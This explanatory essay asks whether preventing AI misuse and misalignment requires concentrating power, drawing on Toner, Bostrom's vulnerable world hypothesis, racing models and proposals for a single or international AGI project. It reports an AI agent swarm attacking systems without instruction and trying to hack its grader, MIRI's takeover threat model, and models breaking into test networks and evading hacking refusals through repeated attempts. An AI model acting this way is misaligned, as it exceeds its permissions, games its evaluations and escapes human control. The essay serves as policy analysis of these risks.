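# Does preventing AI catastrophe require concentrated power, and what would a good future after the AI transition look like?

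## What is the disagreement about?

The AI transition is the shift from an economy and state run by human labour to one in which AI can do nearly all of that work better. Much of the debate about how to get through it concerns two dangers, catastrophic misuse and misalignment. Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to harm a whole society or the world, for example by making a biological weapon. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. In the extreme case, humans lose control of it. Some proposals for preventing these dangers would give great power to a small number of people or institutions. Critics answer that such power could end the freedom to experiment, disagree and change course, and that a future without this freedom would be worth little even if everyone survived.

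Misuse and misalignment call for different precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats malicious use as one category of risk and places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Keeping a dangerous model away from most people helps against misuse, but not if the model's own developer cannot steer it. A mild case of misalignment in 2026 involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and cost little, but Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

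### Toner's dilemma

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes the problem in terms both sides can use in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She grants that catastrophic misuse or misalignment could prevent any open-ended future, so people have to deal with them, but argues that "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded."

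Toner takes the terms "dynamism" and "stasis" from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Dynamism means a world of "constant creation, discovery, and competition", and stasis means a regulated, engineered world that puts stability and control first. In a passage that the blog essay *Progress and Its Enemies* quotes, Postrel asks whether progress needs a central blueprint or comes about through a decentralised, evolutionary process. The distinction cuts across left and right. Postrel counts the opponents of free trade in the 1990s as stasists, both those on the right, who feared for national sovereignty, and those on the left, who feared for social justice.

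Toner thinks this fits the quarrel over AI safety better than the usual charge that safety advocates hate technology or fear all risk. Most of the ones she knows are early adopters who like long-shot bets. What bothers their critics, she suggests, is the taste for control in some of their policies. She names several:

- Having fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. A small number of projects could more easily coordinate if they came close to human-level AI without having solved alignment, and a government would have fewer organisations to oversee.
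- Nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands.
- Licensing, under which a developer would need permission to train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time). For some months in 2023 this was the standard recommendation among policy people worried about human extinction. Toner helped to run two workshops on it that August, which concluded that it was not feasible, at least then.

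She also objects to the habit of asking for a "theory of victory", a fixed end state to steer towards, and dislikes the worldwide surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in connection with his vulnerable world hypothesis. According to that hypothesis, some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governance became far stronger. She does not think AI safety as such is stasist, and she notes that its advocates increasingly count concentrated power among the dangers.

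Toner adds one requirement to Postrel's idea of dynamism, which is that it must include human agency. Otherwise, a busy economy of inventive AI systems would count as dynamic even if humans were dead or powerless. The aim is then some new equilibrium with room for decentralised experiment and risk-taking. It might resemble today's liberal democratic nation-states, but Toner thinks it is more likely to differ from them as much as they differ from feudalism.

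She does not know how to get there, and writes of solutions, "I don't really have them." She favors a few existing ideas, though they don't amount to a plan for stopping a catastrophe. They include transparency, outside audits and defensive technology, some of which she matches to Postrel's five proposed rules for a dynamic society. She also favors openly released models, with some friction before the most capable ones are released.

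As an argument, the dilemma needs four premises:

1. Unless someone prevents it, catastrophic misuse or misalignment could end a dynamic future.
2. Only a massive concentration of power can prevent it.
3. Whoever gained that power would keep it.
4. A future under such power would not be a good one, however safe.

If all four are true, the only way to reach a good future is to leave the dangers unprevented and get lucky. Toner asserts the first and the last. She leaves the second open, which is why her essay ends by searching for a solution. She addresses the third only in a footnote, where she remarks that in nearly every theory of victory she has heard, a single project builds the decisive AI, and that supporters usually leave what happens next for later.

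### Three things called concentration

Premises 2 and 4 both speak of concentrated power, and it is easy to slide from one meaning to another between them.

"Concentrated power" sometimes means that few actors control the strongest AI. Nonproliferation or a cut in the number of projects would increase this kind of concentration, but that need not give those actors power over anything else. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, yet it lacks the authority to arrange a slowdown alone. Amodei writes that some of the coordination between companies that would slow the race is "legally challenging" and needs government support. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues more generally that very good AI does not automatically put its owner in charge of key institutions, since the people who run them now will fight to keep their positions.

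A second meaning is an authority that can forbid dangerous acts. A drug regulator, for example, can keep a medicine off the market through years of clinical trials. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses this delay as an example of how institutions slow a technology down. But legislators define the regulator's remit, courts can overturn its decisions, and it has no say over schools or the army. Proposals for this kind of authority over AI are now quite specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. It cites banking as a precedent for the evaluators, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff.

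Under general rule, by contrast, a small group makes all the important decisions and nobody outside it can check them. No institution today has such power. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a fictional scenario, beginning in 2029, in which the US government merges all American AI development into one secret council of officials and laboratory executives to stay ahead of China. By 2035, the executives' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options, and filter what everyone else learns.

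Premise 4 is very plausible if the power in question is general rule, but much less plausible if it is the power of a drug regulator, or of three companies with a lead of some months. The policies on Toner's list concentrate these lesser powers, either capability or the power to forbid. So the dilemma holds only if protection against catastrophe requires general rule, or if the lesser powers tend to grow into it. 80,000 Hours fears that they will, because today's checks and balances arose in a world that runs on human labour and where abilities are fairly even, and a large AI advantage could erode them. The risk is presumably greatest where the same people hold both the strongest AI and the power to forbid. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's first essay on roughly this ground. He does not want the industry to police itself, least of all under the lead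 of the company that is winning the race. Amodei's later proposals meet part of the objection, because they would put the limits into law.

### Who holds the strongest AI in December 2026

A few companies have the most capable AI models, and their lead over everyone else is a matter of months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are less capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight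 models on 3 December with public closed models. A closed model had first matched the score of the overall open-weight leader, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier, and that of the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days earlier. The lag behind the laboratories' private models may be longer. It is also longer in hacking and network defence, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at half a year or slightly more. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer, and by these figures it is short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall a model's weights once they release them, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

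### Who rejects which premise

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, attributes much of the disagreement to different forecasts. In his account, one school expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, so its members want it shared and see no reason why a small group in one country should decide who gets it. The other school thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, so its members consider who shares in the benefits a secondary question.

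Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to rejecting premise 1. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and oppose treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they doubt that capability alone determines how fast AI changes society, because people and organisations change slowly. If that is right, societies have more time to adapt than premise 1 suggests, though it doesn't rule out a catastrophe from a single act of misuse.

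The same three writers reject premise 2. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work once dangerous capabilities have spread, and above all a society better able to withstand harm. They claim both that concentration will not last and that it is not needed, but the lag figures support only the first claim. If models spread and the defences fail, the danger in premise 1 remains. Amodei's position also falls well short of premise 2. He assumes "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI and thinks that careful development, backed by laws, can make the risks very small, an approach that requires some power to forbid but not general rule.

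Others think that concentrated capability, at least, already offers some protection. In early December, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after new advances in cryptography. Discussing the episode in *AI #197* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warned that some of what AI learns to do could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is a fair point about who finds a weakness first, but it does little to show how large the lead has to be, or whether one company would be better than three.

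Supporters of a temporary lead have to deny premise 3. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended what he calls Plan C. In Buterin's summary, the companies most serious about alignment race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and use it to make one system as safe as they can. They release that system just before less careful rivals catch up. Plan C is not Alexander's first choice, and he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) makes clear in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Buterin finds the plan functionally the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both assume that "we are the good guys", and any rival can assume that too. This is a strong objection to racing, but it does not settle whether the winner would hand anything back, which Plan C also depends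 on.

Hardly anyone argues at length against premise 4. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the objections that the future might still be all right under concentrated power and that such power could reduce other risks from AI, but it ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. One can also accept the conflict and take a side, a position Toner mentions. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, agrees that advanced AI could be extremely powerful, but he considers centralised power a graver danger than a misaligned superintelligence and would rather risk the latter. He can hold this view without denying any of the four premises.

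## Could a dangerous technology make central control necessary?

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case that only a massive concentration of power can prevent catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented.

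Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could try to keep the discovery secret, but others would soon have the same idea, and he could hardly persuade them to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities have burned, there are paid informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing the wrong materials. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order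 break down entirely.

### What the hypothesis claims

More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition is roughly today's world order. It has three features:

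- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between countries when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

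He describes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world:

- Type-1, or "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring it about.
- Type-2a, or "safe first strike": a few powerful actors gain both the means to devastate civilisation and a reason to use them. If each Cold War superpower had been able to track the other's missile submarines, for example, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and mutual fear could have started a war.
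- Type-2b, or "worse global warming": a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up. His example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3.
- Type-0, or "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who are well coordinated and mean no harm go ahead and are unlucky. Something like this happened on a small scale in 1954, when the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

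Type-1 matters most for the question of who should have access to powerful AI. Whether a technology is Type-1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm one use does. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that needs a year to build one crude nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

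### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four possible responses. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks doing so would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently stagnate. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can gain time, but it won't solve the problem permanently if destruction remains easier than defence.

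Changing people's motives would also achieve little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. The estimate is low because he is uncertain how many people in the residual it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number could be anything from one to a million, with equal weight on each factor of ten, halving the residual would make a difference in only about one case in twenty.

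That leaves preventive policing inside states and effective governance between them. Policing would have to stop even people whom no punishment deters. Global governance would have to stop states from attacking each other and ensure that each one polices its own citizens, since a pandemic that killed billions could start in a single country that declined to monitor them. Some dangers require much less control. Even in "worse global warming", emissions take time to build up, so it would be enough to punish polluters afterwards and catch most of them.

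To show what intensive policing might involve, he describes a system he deliberately gave an Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. It passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. A government might have to build it before anyone knew of a specific danger, because there could be only hours or days of warning. The government could leave it mostly unused, but he acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would create some of the risk of totalitarian rule even if nobody intended to use the system that way.

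He also warns that despots could use the surveillance system against rebels, and that people who knew they were always on record might become guarded and conventional. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. To reduce these risks, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate.

Bostrom does not say whether the world should build any of this, and he says almost nothing about how serious the downsides are. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He might start with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

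He argues only for a power to forbid acts that nearly everyone condemns. Taken at face value, his argument doesn't justify authority over schools, taxes or elections. Yet an institution that could watch everyone in real time would already have much of what it needed to govern everything else. He also accepts that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose the scheme on everyone else.

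### The arithmetic of access

In a note, Bostrom points out that if many actors can each independently take some action, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. If *n* people have the means to cause a disaster, and each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year, then each refrains with probability 1 − *p* and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster that year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

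If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the yearly risk is about 63% with a million people and about 0.1% with a thousand. Over ten years, disaster is practically certain with a million people, while the risk with a thousand is about 1%. This is the best simple argument for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands.

When *p* is small, though, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. Making each person a thousand times less likely to cause a disaster helps as much as cutting the number of people a thousandfold. *p* depends on whether someone wants to cause a disaster, whether they are able to, and whether anyone stops them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, but that covers only whether someone wants to cause a disaster. Nobody has measured *p* as a whole,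 and the table shows how much the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Who has access, and what else is true | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| A million people, *p* one in a million | 63% |
| A thousand people, same *p* | 0.1% |
| A million people, but defences stop 99.9% of attempts | 0.1% |
| A million people, but all the attempts fall in one year out of ten | 10% |
| A thousand people, plus a 1% chance that the controllers misuse their power | 1.1% |

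Defence works by lowering *p*, which is the aim of defensive acceleration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the steps between an initial harm and a lasting catastrophe. The harm has to spread, attempts to intervene have to fail, and for the worst outcomes recovery has to fail too. Each step is a chance to stop the process. But if one successful attempt could kill billions, even a very good defence may not be enough. With a million people at the original *p*, stopping 99% of attempts still leaves a yearly risk of about 1%, or nearly 10% over a decade.

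The formula also holds only if people act independently, and often they don't. One attack can inspire imitators, and a war can give thousands of people the same motive at once. In the table's fourth row, the average *p* is still one in a million, but it is ten times higher in one year out of ten and zero in the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year falls from 63% to 10%, but a bad year has about ten disasters. Clustering therefore reduces the risk if one incident is enough to end civilisation, but increases it if devastation takes many incidents close together, as with "easy nukes", where each bomb destroys a single city. Defences can fail together too. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share the same models and infrastructure.

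The basic formula also leaves out the risk posed by the people in control. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that they use the technology against everyone else. Restricting access to a thousand people still looks much safer if the alternative is a 63% risk. But if *p* is one in a billion, a million people with access pose a risk of only 0.1%, and the restriction makes the world about ten times more dangerous. The restriction could be even worse if the controllers' misuse led to lock-in, an arrangement of power that later people cannot change.

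Bostrom does consider rulers who harm their own people. An AI police force could suppress any revolt, and robots could replace the workers whom a ruler would otherwise need alive. He thinks the same conditions would often weaken the motive for mass killing, since the police would keep the ruler in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to support everyone. But this is no reassurance about oppression. Small groups can also lose control of dangerous technology they hold. He notes that coup leaders had all three Soviet "nuclear briefcases" during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev.

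### Does AI give many people such power?

The arithmetic matters for AI only if access to a model makes an ordinary person much better able to cause a disaster. Biology is the obvious place to look, because a single release of a pathogen could do extreme harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials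 to use.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

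This is good evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The main limitation now is that the strongest models of December 2026 are far more capable than those tested. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

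In hacking, AI can do the whole job on a computer, and there the evidence points the other way. Britain's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network for practising attacks (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

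The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. With active defenders, some of those runs might have ended early. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports weaker results on harder targets. In tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top "Elite" level.

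The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which the public version keeps. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much this lowers *p* depends on how often people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made twenty attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be lower, since OpenAI also monitors high-risk users and applies stricter limits to them. An open-weight model offers no such protection, because users can retrain it. If the best open-weight models stay about half a year behind in hacking, as Barry estimates, people will be able to download something comparable to Astra during 2027.

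Real-world attacks have begun to follow. In September, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI favoured attackers over defenders. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By late November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks much more than the attackers' goals. In the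 formula's terms, the number of people who want to do harm stays about the same, but more of them are able to do it.

None of this amounts to a Type-1 vulnerability yet. A break-in at one company does far less harm than the death of 15% of humanity, and defenders can often repair the damage and close the hole. So far, AI has most clearly spread destructive ability in areas where a single incident does limited harm. In biology, where one incident could kill that many people, the best trial found that AI helped only modestly, but it tested models that are now well out of date.

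### Gray balls

When Toner criticises Bostrom's paper, people often ask whether she thinks black balls aren't real, or that the world could deal with them without central control. She replies that if black balls are real, she thinks humanity is probably doomed. She also complains that much thinking about AI safety fixates on remedies for a world with black balls and neglects the harm those remedies would do in a world without them. She adds that many technologies may be some shade of gray, with a level of risk that depends on the society around them, and that treating all of those as black would be a mistake.

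The complaint about remedies is a good one, because the Panopticon would do harm from the first day, whether or not the urn held a black ball. The point about gray balls also fits Bostrom's framework better than it may seem, since he too defines the danger relative to a social order. The disagreement is about how much that order would have to change. A design for a pathogen is less dangerous where companies that make DNA screen their orders, which does not require everyone to wear a camera. Universal surveillance would be necessary only for a technology close to "easy nukes", one that needs only ordinary materials, works quickly and leaves no other point at which to intervene.

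The best answer to Toner is that gray-ball technologies can become more dangerous. Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks people should ask how vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. Superintelligent AI might uncover new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Defence often needs society-wide coordination, which can only happen as fast as institutions act. So a technology that a society could have absorbed over twenty years might devastate it if it arrived in one. AI progress in hacking gives some idea of the pace. The AI Security Institute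 reports that no model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, and that models were beating the hardened network by December.

This makes Toner's reply less reassuring, but it does not restore the case for a central controller. Nielsen compares the task to fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. Societies control fire mainly through better building materials, building codes, alarms and fire services, rather than through safeguards built into matches. Nielsen agrees with Bostrom that surveillance usually plays an important part in safety, but he thinks relying on a trusted authority to run it creates a single point of failure and invites authoritarianism. He would rather build limits into the surveillance technology, for instance by screening DNA orders while they remain encrypted. He concedes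 that nobody yet knows how to do this for surveillance in general.

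## Would fewer AI developers make loss of control less likely?

When the danger is loss of control rather than misuse, the case for concentration is that it would reduce competition. Companies and countries that race each other have a reason to skimp on safety, so perhaps they would be more careful if there were fewer of them.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. They assume the first true AI will be very powerful and transformative, which gives every team a reason to finish first.

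### How racing trades safety for speed

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

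A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions makes up for half the skill gap between the worst possible team and the best if *µ* is 2, but only a tenth of it if *µ* is 10.

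Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The expected gain is *εse*/*µ* and the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the two are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or take full precautions if that value is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if teams take full precautions.

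Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. It sets *s* to that lead divided by *e*, because the runner-up then gains nothing by taking more risk. With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

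| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk is lower with fewer teams in every row, but it is also lower when there is less enmity between teams. When capabilities are public, halving the enmity among five teams reduces risk almost as much as reducing their number to two.

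Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know each other's strength. A team that knows only its own strength takes risks only if it is weak, so a disaster requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak. When everyone's strength is public, a close race is enough, even between strong teams. Adding teams can even reduce the risk. If *µ* is 10, enmity is total and teams know only their own strength, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a group of five is more likely to include a team strong enough to win without cutting corners. If capabilities are public instead, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

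AI in 2026 looks most like the public case. Companies publish their benchmark scores, and the leaders are almost level. They do take some precautions, although the model, taken literally, predicts that tied leaders will take almost none. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training after the July incident, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold in late August. The model leaves out customers, regulators and reputations, all of which can give companies reasons to take precautions.

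In another respect the model is too hopeful, because it assumes that full precautions always work. A team with no rivals would have no reason to take less than full precautions, so under that assumption a single project would be perfectly safe. If full precautions instead work with probability *q*, and every team's chance of success shrinks by the same factor, the teams' choices don't change, since all their payoffs shrink together. If *q* is 90%, going from five hostile teams with public capabilities to one raises the chance of success from 30% to 90%. If *q* is 10%, it goes from 3% to 10%. So the benefit of a single project depends mostly on whether its developers would know how to make the AI safe if they had the time.

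### A single project, national or international

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The merged project would work closely with the US government, which would presumably have to forbid domestic rivals. Nearly the same people would then have both the capability to build AGI and the power to stop others in the US from building it.

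Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle the arrival of advanced AI, expects that having fewer developers would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could restrain several companies too, and competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all Western computing power might widen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the crucial point. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a single project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. It might also provoke China into trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) similarly warns that major world powers "will not sit idly by" if they think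 an adversary is building something that could give it a decisive advantage. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a bigger lead.

The effect on security is just as hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large one would employ many people whom a spy could approach.

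Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, including by making a coup easier. It holds this view loosely, but argues that readers shouldn't be confident that centralising would be good. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, and acknowledges that a high enough risk could reverse its conclusion. The disagreement about a single project is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is.

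Two of Forethought's alternatives would give different kinds of power to a central body and to private companies. In one, a central project does only the initial training and safety tests, and must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. In the other, several companies keep building AI but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system. The second looks better for reducing racing without a monopoly, since the central body would have no AI capability of its own. But it would need to be good at judging safety and able to refuse powerful companies.

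An international project could reduce both the number of teams and the hostility between them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might build AGI together, though Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. One version is a US-led coalition modeled on Intelsat, the consortium governments formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites. This coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project.

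The joint project would hold the capability, while member governments would have votes and need to stop rival projects at home. More people would have a say than in a national project, but if China stayed outside, the most important rivalry would remain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. If the joint project succeeded first, the world would then be governed under the voting rules of something like a satellite consortium.

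### A treaty that stops everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the alignment problem for two decades, thinks *q* is close to zero for superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses humans at everything. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning. An AI that can carry out long, difficult projects has to pursue goals persistently. Current training shapes a system's behavior but doesn't reliably determine its goals, so a superintelligence would probably end up with goals nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no human interference. Developers could not safely test whether the system would seize power, because a real test would have to give it the chance to do so.

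On this view, it doesn't matter whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds advanced AI first. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

When MIRI posted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, critics objected that the essay relies on a very fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. One thought that three years with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, since people could use those systems to work on safety. A defender compared this to a city raising a baby dragon. The city can't learn from this what will happen once the dragon can defeat its army, and a hundred dragons with a hundred owners pose the same problem. The critic answered that conditions can differ in ways that don't matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.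 This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the ability to take over is a difference that matters. If the defender is right, having either fewer or more developers hardly helps.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) on MIRI's governance team draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and initially be the only members of its governing council. They reason that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

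The treaty would work through the computing used to train AI:

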